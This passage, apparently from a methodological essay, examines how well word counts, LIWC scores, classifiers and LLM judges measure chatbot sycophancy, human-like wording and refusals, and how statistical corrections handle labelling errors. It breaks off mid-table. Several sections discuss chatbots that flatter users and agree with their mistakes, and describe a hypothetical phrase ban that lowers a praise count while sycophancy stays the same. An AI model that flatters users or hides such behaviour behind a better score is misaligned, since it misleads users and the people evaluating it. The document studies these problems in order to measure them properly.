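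Readers' ratings of obsequiousness and uncritical agreement were correlated, at 0.61 and 0.49. Some correlation was almost inevitable, because the researchers had told each chatbot either to agree and flatter or to do neither. The figures therefore don't show how closely the two are related in chatbots without such instructions, or whether praise is a good sign of agreement in those chatbots.

Readers can recognise flattery in any wording, but the scale doesn't measure whether the chatbot's agreement was deserved. The score rises when the chatbot supports the user's viewpoint and falls when it disagrees or questions assumptions. A chatbot that correctly confirmed that a user's files were empty could therefore score high on uncritical agreement. Rehani and colleagues designed the scale for personal and moral conversations, which often have no correct answer. When there is one, an evaluator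 would need to check the chatbot's response against it separately.

Rehani and colleagues also had GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate 838 conversations on the scale. All three clearly distinguished the two kinds of chatbot, and the researchers conclude that language models can do what human raters do. The excitement ratings give some reason to doubt this. GPT-4's ratings differed by 2.16 points between the chatbots, while people's ratings differed by about 0.4 points in the two earlier studies, which used smaller sets of the same conversations. A single overall impression of each chatbot may have influenced all of GPT-4's ratings. If so, its total score could identify a chatbot told to be sycophantic, but its separate scores would not reliably show whether the problem was praise, agreement or enthusiasm.

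## Do first-person and emotion words show how human-like a model seems?

People often treat chatbots as if they had feelings or a personality, which researchers call anthropomorphism. Researchers worry that it leads users to trust a chatbot too much, tell it private things or become emotionally dependent on it. Words like "I" and "happy" are a tempting measure of how human-like a model seems because they are easy to count.

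Studies of anthropomorphism measure three things. One is the model's wording, as when a chatbot writes "I love hiking". Another is users' impression that the chatbot is human-like. The third is how people write about AI, as when a researcher calls a model "confused". Counting first-person or emotion words measures only the model's wording. To learn about users' impressions, researchers have to ask users or study their behaviour.

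For writing about AI, Cheng and colleagues developed a measure called AnthroScore, which Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, applied to the abstracts of computer science papers. A program hides the words in a sentence that refer to the AI system, and a language model estimates how well different pronouns would fit the gap:

AnthroScore = log(P(he or she) / P(it))

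If "he" and "she" together have a probability of 0.06 and "it" has 0.02, the ratio is 3 and the score is about 1.1. A score above zero means the sentence treats the system more like a person than a thing. Among abstracts that mention large language models, the share with at least one such sentence rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024. This is a change in how researchers write, which could have happened even if no chatbot had changed its wording.

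### Why "I" swamped the other signs

AnthroBench, the most thorough test of models' wording, covers 14 behaviours in four categories (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*).

| Category | Behaviours |
|---|---|
| Personhood | Sentience, personal history, personal relationships, first-person pronouns |
| Internal states | Desires, emotions, agency |
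| Physical embodiment | Having a body, movement, sensory input |
| Relationship-building | Empathy, validation, relatability, claiming a friendship or romance with the user |

A language model played the user and tried to draw these behaviours out, for example by asking what the chatbot had enjoyed doing as a child. Four chatbots from 2024 each had 960 conversations and gave five replies in each. Three language models then checked every reply for 13 of the behaviours, and a behaviour counted as present if at least two of them found it. One of the three, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was also one of the four chatbots. For pronouns, a program searched for ten words, from "I" and "me" to "ourselves".

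First-person pronouns and validation (affirming the user's feelings or opinions) were the only behaviours that appeared in more than half of every chatbot's replies. Pronouns counted as a personhood behaviour, and the others in that category were much rarer, so the category's total mostly reflected how often a chatbot wrote "I". Suppose chatbot A uses a first-person pronoun in 60 of 100 replies and makes three other personhood claims, such as describing its childhood, while chatbot B uses a pronoun in 50 replies and makes ten such claims. A's total is 63 and B's is 60, so A looks slightly more human-like, although B makes more than three times as many claims about a personal life. To avoid this problem, the researchers also published their charts without pronouns. In further tests of two of the chatbots, they plotted pronouns separately, and personhood claims came third of the four categories,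 behind relationship-building and internal states.

A pronoun count can also miss how the pronoun is used. "I'm an AI, so I had no childhood" scores the same as "I'm a twin, so I had no privacy", although the first speaker denies being human and the second implies it. When a chatbot drafts a cover letter, "I" refers to the user. AnthroBench largely avoided such drafts because its simulated users asked for advice instead of documents, but they are common in everyday use.

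First-person pronouns don't always rise and fall with warmth either. GPT-4o used them slightly more often when the researchers made the simulated user sceptical and challenging, but it did slightly more relationship-building when they made the user lonely and in need of support. An evaluator who counted only pronouns might have concluded that the conversation with the sceptical user was more intimate.

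Pronouns are at least easy to identify. To check the language models' judgments, 37 people labelled a sample of 924 exchanges, with three raters for each. Pairs of raters agreed only 56% of the time on whether a reply showed empathy (Krippendorff's alpha 0.11), compared with 87% for personal history (alpha 0.62). The behaviours that are hardest to label may matter more. Ibrahim and colleagues consider pronouns relatively innocuous, but warn that expressions of empathy and attachment can make users dependent on a chatbot.

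### Whether people noticed

AnthroBench is unusual in checking whether its results matched users' impressions. It tested Gemini 1.5 Pro with two sets of instructions. One told the model to use first-person pronouns, express emotions, form friendships and behave as though it were sentient and had a body, and the other told it to do none of these. Each of 1,101 people chatted with one version for 10 to 20 minutes and then rated it on four five-point scales, such as machine-like to human-like.

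The human-like version averaged 4.00 and the other 3.25. If one person from each group were picked at random, the one who met the human-like version would have given the higher rating about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. Participants also described the chatbot in a short paragraph, which the researchers scored with AnthroScore. The median description of the human-like version was about four times as likely to suit "he" or "she" as "it", compared with three times for the other version.

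The experiment is good evidence that the 14 behaviours together affect how human-like a chatbot seems. It is little evidence about pronouns, because the instructions changed all the behaviours at once. A chatbot that agrees to go for a run with the user, as the human-like version was supposed to, would probably seem odd or human-like whatever pronouns it used. Testing the pronoun count would require two versions that differed only in their pronouns.

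The plain version's instructions ruled out first-person pronouns, feelings and empathy, yet people still gave it an average score of 3.01 on the scale from machine-like to human-like, almost exactly the midpoint. Fluent conversation may be enough to create part of the impression of a human-like model, and no list of human-like words would measure that effect.

### Human-like wording without "I"

Many cues contain no first-person word at all. For DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, five researchers collected 395 chatbot outputs from 50 sources, including news articles and social media posts. They sorted the wording that might make a system seem human into 19 types. A pronoun count would give all of these examples a score of zero:

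| Type of expression | Example |
|---|---|
| Emotion | "Love that show!" |
| Relationship | "proud of you!" |
| Reciprocation | "Your boyfriend made you come here?" |
| Disagreeableness | "Why are you so stubborn?" |
| Vulnerability | "Please just end this conversation" |
| Morality | "It's not good to be mean to someone who doesn't deserve it" |

Emojis and the user's name can have the same effect. A count of emotion words would include "love" and "proud", but probably not the question about the boyfriend, which seems human because it responds to what the user just said.

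DeVrio and colleagues argue that disclaimers such as "I'm just a language model!" may contribute to anthropomorphism because they suggest that the system can reflect on what it is, even though developers might add them to make a chatbot seem less like a person. Their taxonomy also includes hedges such as "maybe", for a similar reason. A single hedge could therefore raise a model's scores for uncertainty, sycophancy and human-likeness at once.

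These examples show what a pronoun count can miss, but not how much it misses in practice. The researchers looked for outputs that someone had already described as human-like or harmful, and they interpreted "human-like" broadly. Ordinary replies may contain far fewer of these cues. The study also didn't test how strongly each type of cue affects readers.

Some evaluators have dropped the pronoun count. Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026), in *Not What, But How*, had a language model look for nine of AnthroBench's other behaviours in about 1.1 million replies to questions from Reddit. Two people checked a sample of 150 replies and accepted the model's empathy labels 94% and 95% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 56% agreement on empathy in AnthroBench, whose raters had to decide for themselves whether a reply showed empathy. The two checkers saw the model's label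 and said whether it was correct, and people may accept a debatable label that they wouldn't have chosen.

### Banning the words on the list

If human-like wording causes problems, a developer could tell a model to avoid it. *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* (Miller, 2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 4 on 30 programming tasks. In half of 780 short conversations, the model received seven rules, such as avoiding first-person words, apologies and pleasantries, and in the other half it received no special instructions. A program then removed any code from the replies and searched the rest for 82 patterns.

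| Group of markers | Examples | No rules | Seven rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person words | I, we, let's | 735 | 1 |
| Conversational framing | basically, the thing is | 178 | 2 |
| Emotion and warmth | unfortunately, great question | 119 | 0 |
| Hedges | perhaps, might be | 116 | 23 |
| Social formulas | happy to help, good luck | 78 | 0 |
| Continuity | as mentioned, earlier | 4 | 6 |
| Preferences | recommend, ideally | 3 | 1 |
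| Total | | 1,233 | 33 |

The total number of markers fell by 97%. Replies also became about half as long, but this explains little of the drop, because the rate fell from roughly 0.60 to 0.03 markers per 100 words. First-person words made up 60% of the original total, so here too the overall score was mainly a pronoun count.

The rules banned the kinds of wording that the program counted, and even named some of the words, so the result is strong evidence that Claude follows style instructions. It is much weaker evidence that the replies seemed less human, because nobody rated them. Miller thinks the most pressing open question is whether the plainer style changes how people use the tool, for instance by making them check its work more often.

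Readers may well notice the missing pronouns. Miller cites a study by Cheng and colleagues in which crowd workers had to make a model's text less human-like, and they almost always removed the model's references to itself first. Self-reference is therefore an obvious cue, though it does not necessarily affect trust.

Miller used an adapted version of AnthroScore instead of human readers, and the score fell from −0.96 to −1.94. The original measure is for sentences about an AI system, but these sentences were written by one. If a sentence contained a first-person pronoun, the program hid that pronoun and tested whether "he", "she" or "it" would fit. If a sentence had no first-person pronoun, the program added "The" and a gap at the beginning, which pushed the score towards the machine-like end. It did this for 77% of sentences without the rules and 99% with them. Removing pronouns would therefore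 have lowered the score even if nothing else had changed, so the adapted AnthroScore isn't an independent check on the first measure.

Most of the 33 remaining matches were hedges, and Miller found that these tended to be comments about code, such as "could be shorter". "Earlier" can likewise refer to a previous line of a program instead of a previous conversation. Once the real cases are removed, false alarms make up a larger share of the remaining matches, as with toxicity classifiers after filtering.

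### Why a machine can score high on "Authentic"

Researchers also run psychological dictionaries on models' text. These dictionaries were developed to learn about people from their writing, so the scores may not mean the same thing when the writer is a machine. Psychologists call this a question of measurement invariance, meaning whether equal scores reflect equal amounts of what is being measured in every group.

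LIWC's "Authentic" score is a good test case. *Decoding AI Authorship* (Alsadhan, 2026) describes it as a measure of sincerity, honesty and personal disclosure. High scores suggest genuine, self-reflective writing, and low scores suggest formal or distant writing. Alsadhan asked three models to imitate two poets and two politicians, then compared the models' scores with those of the real authors. The table gives median scores, on a scale from 1 to 99.

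| Author and form | Real author | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walt Whitman, poems | 60.48 | 88.42 | 84.35 | 92.64 |
| William Wordsworth, poems | 25.70 | 80.70 | 77.65 | 91.47 |
| Donald Trump, tweets | 17.84 | 26.78 | 10.18 | 16.00 |
| Barack Obama, tweets | 19.26 | 8.42 | 3.06 | 7.47 |

In the first row, all three models score as more sincere than Whitman while pretending to be him, but the score can't show that they were more sincere. People's wording can be a clue to their sincerity if those who write openly about themselves tend to use different words from those who hold something back. A model can produce the same words as an open writer because it has learned what personal poetry looks like, even though it discloses nothing about itself when it writes in Whitman's voice about a boyhood on Long Island.

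LIWC's makers had reason to think that λ in the equation *x* = λ*f* + *e* was above zero for human writers, so that a higher score indicated more sincerity. Nobody has shown this for language models. Their high scores could come entirely from *e*, which here includes the style the user asked for.

The rest of the table supports this explanation. GPT-4o scored 88.42 as Whitman and 8.42 as Obama. The difference between verse and tweets is a likelier cause of this gap than a change in the model's honesty, since both politicians also scored much lower than Whitman. Even among human writers, the score is doubtful as a measure of character, because it would rate Wordsworth as far less sincere than Whitman.

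The tweets are also very short. Obama's averaged 15 words, so a single "I" makes up almost 7% of a typical tweet. The middle half of his tweets' scores spanned 68 points, most of the scale. LIWC's formula is proprietary, so outsiders can't work out exactly which words were responsible for the scores.

In a second study, *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* (Alsadhan, 2026), six models wrote tweets that conveyed particular emotions. Alsadhan concludes that the models' "Authentic" scores were inflated, often exceeding 90, while people's were more moderate. The published figures, which cover only two or three models for each emotion, support this for irony, sarcasm and anticipation. But human posts scored 98 or 99 for anger, sadness, joy, fear and surprise, so the models could hardly have scored higher. The human scores may be this high because many people who post about an emotion write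 "I feel".

The sincerity score fails most clearly on sarcasm. Gemini's sarcastic tweets scored 97.86, while people's scored 37.29. Sarcastic writers usually mean something other than what they write, so a near-perfect score makes no sense.

### Angry tweets with a cheerful score

LIWC also gives each text a "Tone" score, which is high for positive emotion and low for negative emotion. In the same study, people's angry posts scored 1.00, the lowest possible value. Angry posts by GPT-4o scored 93.14 and those by DeepSeek scored 94.25, which would indicate very positive emotion.

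Alsadhan takes such gaps as a sign that the models express emotion unrealistically. However, the models had been told not to name the emotion or use direct synonyms, while the people who wrote the human posts had no such restriction. A model that isn't allowed to write "angry" or "furious" might write, "Two hours on hold, then cut off. Wonderful service, lovely people." A reader would recognise the anger, but LIWC would count "wonderful" and "lovely" as positive words. Since nobody rated how angry the tweets sounded, the low and high scores can't show whether the models failed to express anger or LIWC failed to detect it.

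A trained classifier had similar trouble. Alsadhan trained BERT to recognise ten emotions and tested it on writing by people and by models. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Trained on | Tested on human posts | Tested on models' tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Human posts | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| Models' tweets | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| Both | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The models' tweets contained recognisable signs of each emotion, since a classifier trained on them could tell the emotions apart. But these signs were mostly different from those in human posts. The ban on naming emotions probably accounts for some of the difference. The way Alsadhan assembled the human posts may also contribute, because irony and sarcasm came from separate collections and the classifier could have learned to recognise the collection instead of the emotion.

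Measures don't always transfer this badly. In a parallel test on Arabic texts, a classifier trained on human writing to identify personality traits scored 0.45 on other human texts and 0.54 on texts by models. The human collection had only 1,335 texts, and both scores are low. Still, the result is a reason to test each measure on machine text before trusting it or ruling it out.

### When a model rewrites a person's words

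People now use models to polish a lot of the text they draft. Psychologists have long used word choice as a clue to personality and mental health, so it matters whether those clues remain after editing.

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) includes a story whose narrator is strapped to a chair. The opening contains five first-person words out of 42, or 11.9 per 100. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 for a more concise version, it used four out of 19, or 21.1 per 100. The narrator's situation and the story's author are the same, but if first-person words were treated as a sign of self-absorption, the score would nearly double.

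The researchers also had three models polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 scientific abstracts, all written by people before ChatGPT's release. The content stayed much the same, but the style became more uniform. Variance in writing complexity fell by 21% to 50% across the study's datasets and models.

The variance in word use can fall without weakening its correlation with personality. If every writer's score for some type of word moved halfway towards the average, the variance would fall by 75%, but the writers would stay in the same order and the correlation would be unchanged. Only fixed cut-offs would fail, such as a rule that flags anyone who uses more than a certain proportion of sad words.

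The link between word use and the writer is more likely to weaken if a model changes some people's writing more than others'. Sourati and colleagues report that rewriting amplified patterns associated with dominant characteristics and suppressed others. An edited text may then reflect its writer less and the model's usual style more, even though its meaning has barely changed.

This probably affects ordinary writing already. After ChatGPT's release, the variance in complexity also declined in Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts. In the stories and abstracts, but not the news articles, the amount of text that a detector attributed to AI helped predict the later changes. The timing can't prove that AI was the cause, but a psychologist who validated a word list on essays from 2015 would need to recheck it before using it on essays that people may have polished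 with a chatbot.

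## Can counts be used to compare models, and can their errors be corrected?

An evaluator who only wants to know which of two models refuses more often may not need exact rates. A word count that missed half of every model's refusals would still rank the models correctly, provided its false alarms were equally common for each. The ranking can be wrong when the count misses a larger share of one model's refusals than another's, which statisticians call differential error. To check for this, people have to label a sample of each model's replies, and evaluators can use the same labels to correct the rates.

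### From the measured rate to the true rate

Health researchers face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Rogan and Gladen showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate and worked out how to adjust it.

Their reasoning carries over to a list of refusal phrases. The list flags some true refusals (its recall) and wrongly flags some other replies (1 − specificity). Adding the two groups gives

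measured rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

In Quan and colleagues' toxin study, a phrase list flagged 28.5% of 200 replies, with a recall of 0.564 and a specificity of 0.962. The corrected rate is 0.247 / 0.526, or 47%, which necessarily matches the rate from the human labels because recall and specificity were calculated from the same 200 replies. The formula is useful for replies that nobody has read. If the list flagged 20% of another 10,000 replies, the corrected rate would be 0.162 / 0.526, or 31%.

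The denominator, known as Youden's J, measures how well the list separates refusals from other replies. It is 1 for a perfect list and 0 for one that flags both at the same rate. At 0 the formula fails, because the measured rate is the same whatever the true rate is.

The formula can also give impossible answers, as Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. With the toxin study's figures, it corrects a measured refusal rate below 3.8% to a negative rate, and one above 56.4% to a rate over 100%. In a large set of replies, such a result suggests that the list's recall or specificity has changed.

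### Why a shared correction can't fix a ranking

Suppose model A refuses 40% of requests, mostly in stock phrases, and model B refuses 60%, often indirectly. The list's recall is 0.90 for A and 0.45 for B, and its specificity is 0.96 for both. The measured rates are

A: 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.04 = 38.4%

B: 0.60 × 0.45 + 0.40 × 0.04 = 28.6%

so the count ranks the models in the wrong order.

| Refusal rate | Model A | Model B |
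|---|---|---|
| True | 40% | 60% |
| Measured | 38.4% | 28.6% |
| Corrected with the toxin study's error rates | 66% | 47% |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 40% | 60% |

Correcting both models with the toxin study's error rates nearly doubles A's false lead, from 10 points to 19. The formula subtracts the same amount from both measured rates and divides both by 0.526, so it widens the gap but can't change which model is ahead. Pooling human-coded replies from A and B to estimate one recall and one specificity would fail for the same reason, so each model needs its own human-coded sample.

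Recall can differ between models by even more than this, as it did between GPT-4 and a small Mistral model on XSTest's unsafe questions. The count still ranked them correctly because GPT-4 actually refused far more often.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a case where the ranking did reverse. The labeller was a language model, Mistral Large, rather than a word list, but the arithmetic is the same. Mistral Large marked two smaller models' answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with an answer key. According to the key, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5.

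| Method | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 4.8 | – |
| Mistral Large's raw marks | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |

Mistral Large barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (J was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen). The shared correction therefore produced a confident result in the wrong direction. Separate error rates removed the false confidence but gave an interval too wide to be useful.

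Similar error rates don't make a shared correction safe when the models are nearly tied. On maths questions, the two models' accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, and the difference in J could have been due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, and the confidence interval excluded a tie. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between them, with confidence intervals. If these look bad, the evaluator should make a weaker claim rather than look for the formula that gives the most favourable answer.

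### How the human-coded sample widens the interval

Recall and specificity are estimates, and any error in them carries over into the corrected rate. In an East African survey described by Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity, which was estimated from only 32 uninfected people in an earlier study.

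The variance of a corrected rate is approximately

[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n* + θ² × *r*(1 − *r*) / *m*₁ + (1 − θ)² × *s*(1 − *s*) / *m*₀] / *J*²

Here *p* is the measured rate in *n* replies and θ the corrected rate. The recall, *r*, comes from *m*₁ replies coded as refusals, and the specificity, *s*, from *m*₀ coded as non-refusals. Running the list on more replies shrinks only the first term. Dividing by *J*² increases all three terms, by a factor of 3.6 for the list in the toxin study.

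Even with unlimited replies that have no human labels, the corrected count from that list would give a 95% interval of about 47% ± 10 points. The human labels on the 200 replies give 47% ± 7 points on their own. An evaluator estimating the refusal rate for this mix of replies would therefore do better to use the human labels alone.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out when a corrected automatic label is better than human labels alone. If recall and specificity are equal and the true rate is 50%, both must be above about 85%. For a behaviour that appears in 10% of replies, the threshold is about 93%. They tested seven language models as judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies, and none met the condition. One judge met it on another benchmark.

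Comparisons between models are even less precise. Suppose people code 100 replies from each of models A and B. Using those labels to correct each model's count separately gives an estimated gap of 20 ± 20 points, so the models could still be tied. Using the labels alone, without the count, gives 20 ± 14 points.

The correction is more useful when the behaviour becomes more or less common but the error rates stay the same. Suppose users start sending a chatbot more dangerous requests, and it refuses more often but in the same words as before. An old human-coded sample can still correct the new count, even though the refusal rate in that sample is out of date. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains unbiased in this situation.

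Error correction also lets researchers apply a small coded sample to a much larger collection. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers were similar. The researchers estimated its recall (0.871) and specificity (0.968) from 164 pairs and used them to correct results for 65,704 pairs. To get an interval, they repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time redrawing the papers and the error rates at random. They acknowledge that this assumes the error rates are constant across pairs.

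### Combining many counts with a few human labels

The correction uses human labels only to estimate error rates and discards what they show directly about how common the behaviour is. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), uses that information too. For a simple rate, it takes the count's result for all the replies and adds the average error found in the coded sample:

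estimate = count's rate in all replies + (human rate − count's rate) in the coded sample

Suppose an evaluator draws 200 replies at random from 10,000 and gets the toxin study's results, with people labelling 47% as refusals and the list flagging 28.5%. If the list flags 25% of all 10,000, adding the 18.5-point gap from the sample gives an estimate of 43.5%. This is lower than 47% because the list flagged a larger share of the sample than of the full set, which suggests that the sample happened to contain a larger share of refusals.

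The method makes no assumption about how accurate the automatic labels are. But if they are poor, it can give a wider interval than human labels alone, a weakness that *PPI++* (2023) addresses by adding a weight, λ:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (count's rate in all replies − count's rate in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the count. The software chooses the value that makes the estimate most precise, which is about 0.64 for these labels. The table shows approximate 95% intervals from 200 coded replies, assuming the evaluator can run the list on an unlimited number of uncoded ones.

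| Method | Margin of error, in points |
|---|---|
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | ±9.7 |
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 |
| Original prediction-powered inference | ±6.1 |
| PPI++ | ±5.6 |

With the count and 200 human labels, PPI++ is as precise as about 300 human labels alone. For models A and B, with 100 coded replies each, PPI++ narrows the interval for the gap from 20 ± 14 to 20 ± 10. Fiedler reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++ more efficient than Rogan and Gladen's correction. In the biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

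Prediction-powered inference requires the coded replies to be representative of the ones being measured. Suppose an evaluator reuses the 200 labels on a new batch in which the true refusal rate is 20%. If recall and specificity are unchanged, the list flags about 14% of the batch. Adding the old 18.5-point difference gives 33%, while Rogan and Gladen's formula gives the correct 20%. The better method therefore depends on whether the evaluator has a fresh random sample of coded replies or must rely on old error rates.

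Many evaluators want to know more than an overall rate, for instance whether a model refuses more often when a prompt mentions a particular nationality. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a method for such questions called design-based supervised learning. It gives every text a predicted label, based on the automatic label and any other useful information. For texts that people coded, it then adds a correction:

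adjusted label = predicted label + (human label − predicted label) / chance of being coded

If people code a random sample of 100 from 10,000 replies, each reply has a 1% chance of being chosen. The researcher therefore multiplies the error in each coded reply by 100, to account for similar errors in the replies that nobody read, and then uses the adjusted labels in an ordinary regression.

The method works even if the automatic labels are badly biased, as long as every text has a nonzero chance of selection that the researcher knows. An evaluator may therefore code a larger share of flagged replies than of unflagged ones. Coding only flagged replies would violate this condition, because a refusal that the list missed would have no chance of selection.

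Egami and colleagues tried the method on 500 texts that an older language model had labelled for toxicity with 57% accuracy. The toxicity rate calculated from the model's labels alone was off by 34.8 points on average. Adding 100 human labels removed the bias, but the typical error was still 4.9 points, barely lower than the 5.0 from human labels alone. For misinformation, where the model was 78% accurate, combining the labels reduced the typical error from the 5.0 points of human labels alone to 4.3.

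TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) show in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* how differential error can mislead a study even when most labels are right. They compared Perspective's toxicity labels with human labels on 448,000 news comments. Perspective was 92% accurate, but it was more likely to wrongly flag comments that disclosed the writer's race or ethnicity. The researchers found in a regression using Perspective's labels that comments with more likes were slightly less toxic, other things being equal, but they detected no such relationship using human labels.

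Labelling errors can reverse a real effect, though researchers often assume they can only hide one. In one of TeBlunthuis and colleagues' simulations, a classifier with 74% accuracy and differential error produced an effect in the opposite direction from the true one. Their remedy, maximum likelihood adjustment, estimates how the automatic label depends on the true label and on other variables, such as which chatbot wrote the reply. For each uncoded reply, it weights both possible true labels by their probability.

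This method depends on a correct description of how the errors arise. If the list misses more refusals in long replies and the evaluator leaves length out of that description, the result may still be biased. Like the other methods, it also assumes that the human labels are accurate. That assumption is less safe for sycophancy or empathy, on which coders often disagree, than for plain refusals.

Few researchers correct their results for classification errors. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies that used trained text classifiers and found that 85% reported measures such as precision or recall, but only one corrected its results. They say their arguments also apply to dictionaries. They advise researchers to start with human coding and use an automated method only if that doesn't answer the question. Researchers can then reuse the human labels to correct the automated results.

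### When developers remove the phrases

A count's error rates can change suddenly if a developer tells a model to avoid the phrases being counted. Anthropic has done this in its system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. According to Hackaday's *All System Prompts for Anthropic's Claude Revealed* (2024), an early published prompt told Claude not to start replies with obsequious filler. O'Reilly's *Unpacking Claude's System Prompt* reports that Claude Sonnet 4's prompt banned opening with praise for a user's question or idea, such as "great" or "fascinating". Developers can remove such a rule from the prompt once they train the next model to follow it, so outsiders may not know that the rule still affects the model's wording.

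Anthropic also told Claude Code to avoid "You're absolutely right", the phrase that users had complained about and counted. In the same passage, which *Claude Code System Prompt* reproduces, Anthropic told the model to value accuracy over validating users' beliefs and to disagree when necessary. Anthropic was therefore trying to change the behaviour as well as the phrase, but a fall in the phrase count would only be evidence that the model was using the phrase less often.

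Suppose 20% of a chatbot's replies are sycophantic, and a praise count has a recall of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.90. The developer then bans compliments, but the chatbot goes along with users' mistakes as often as before. Recall falls to 0.05 because most sycophantic replies no longer contain praise. Specificity rises to 0.99 because deserved compliments disappear too.

| | Before the ban | After the ban |
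|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic replies | 20% | 20% |
| Replies the count flags | 18% | 1.8% |
| Corrected with the old error rates | 20% | −20.5% |
| Corrected with the new error rates | 20% | 20% |

The count falls by 90% although the chatbot is just as sycophantic as before. The negative corrected rate makes the problem obvious here, but a less thorough ban could produce a believable figure. If the count flagged 12% of replies after the ban, the old error rates would give a corrected rate of 5%, and the developer might report a large improvement.

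New error rates fix the calculation only if they are extremely precise, because J is now just 0.04. If the evaluator estimated specificity at 0.98 instead of 0.99, the corrected rate would be −7% instead of 20%. PPI++ would avoid such extreme results, but its interval would be less than 1% narrower than one from human labels alone, so the count would add almost nothing.

If the phrases disappear completely, the correction can't recover anything. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, describes an automatic check that found no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. When the measured rate is zero, Rogan and Gladen's formula gives zero or less, however many defects the check missed.

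Published prompts are evidence of what Anthropic wanted, not of how Claude's behaviour changed. Miller compared Claude's replies with and without style rules, but no human raters judged the replies. Behaviour can also improve along with a score. Human raters, for example, judged DeepMind's detoxified models less toxic. To find out whether behaviour improved or only the score did, an evaluator needs people to code replies from before and after the change without knowing which version produced them.

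Bans on phrases can also distort comparisons between companies. If one developer bans "great question" and another doesn't, the first developer's chatbot will score better on a praise count even if the two are equally sycophantic. Bans also change over time. According to *Evolution of Claude System Prompts*, Anthropic later removed the rule against flattery and told Sonnet models to avoid "genuinely" and "honestly". An evaluator who tracks Claude with a fixed word list would therefore need a new human-coded sample whenever the model or its prompt changes.

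## Are classifiers and LLM judges better measures?

A classifier or an LLM judge takes in the whole reply, so it can make distinctions that a list of words can't. *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026) gives the example of a 202-word sentence from an interview with the investor Ray Dalio that begins with "I think". A keyword list scored the sentence as emphatic because of the word "everyone". A language model scored it as hedged, because "I think" presents everything after it as a personal opinion. Adding "I think" to the list would help, but a count would still give the phrase the same weight whether it qualified three words or 200.

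Judges can also recognise a behaviour in unfamiliar wording. In Quan and colleagues' toxin study, GPT-4o caught most of the refusals that the phrase list missed.

The drawback is that the evaluator can no longer see how a text got its score. With a word count, anyone can check whether "everyone" is on the list. An evaluator can ask an LLM judge to explain its label, but as Pita points out, the explanation may not be how the judge reached the label.

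The wording of the judge's instructions can also change what the judge measures. Pita compares studies in which language models looked for comments expressing "authority", one of the categories in a theory of moral values. When researchers asked GPT-4 a separate yes-or-no question about each category, it found only about 15% of the comments that people had labelled as authority. When others showed it all the categories at once, it overused the label, and only 13% to 19% of its authority labels were right. The difference might partly reflect the different texts used, but in a third study, which used a single collection, adding worked examples to the prompt turned a 96% overcount into a 38% undercount. Labels for another category, care, stayed fairly stable across the three studies, so a prompt that works for one construct may not work for another.

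### Four labels or two

Some of the best evidence for judges comes from research on personal advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. GPT-4o sorted the replies into explicit rejections, explicit endorsements, implicit endorsements (such as answering the question without comment) and neutral replies. Two trained students then labelled 800 of the replies.

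With all four labels, the students agreed with each other only 49% of the time (kappa 0.31), mostly because they drew the line between implicit endorsement and neutrality in different places. On explicit endorsements and rejections alone, they agreed 84% of the time (kappa 0.67). GPT-4o agreed with each student on these labels at least as well as they agreed with each other (kappas 0.70 and 0.86).

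The researchers therefore left the implicit and neutral replies out of their main measure:

action endorsement rate = explicit endorsements / (explicit endorsements + explicit rejections)

That was a sensible response to unreliable labels, but GPT-4o still selected which replies were explicit enough to keep, and the two high kappas don't cover that selection. This selection matters a great deal for some models. The table shows results for statements describing potentially harmful actions, such as lying to a partner.

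| Model | Replies kept | Endorsement rate | Explicit endorsements as a share of all replies |
|---|---|---|---|
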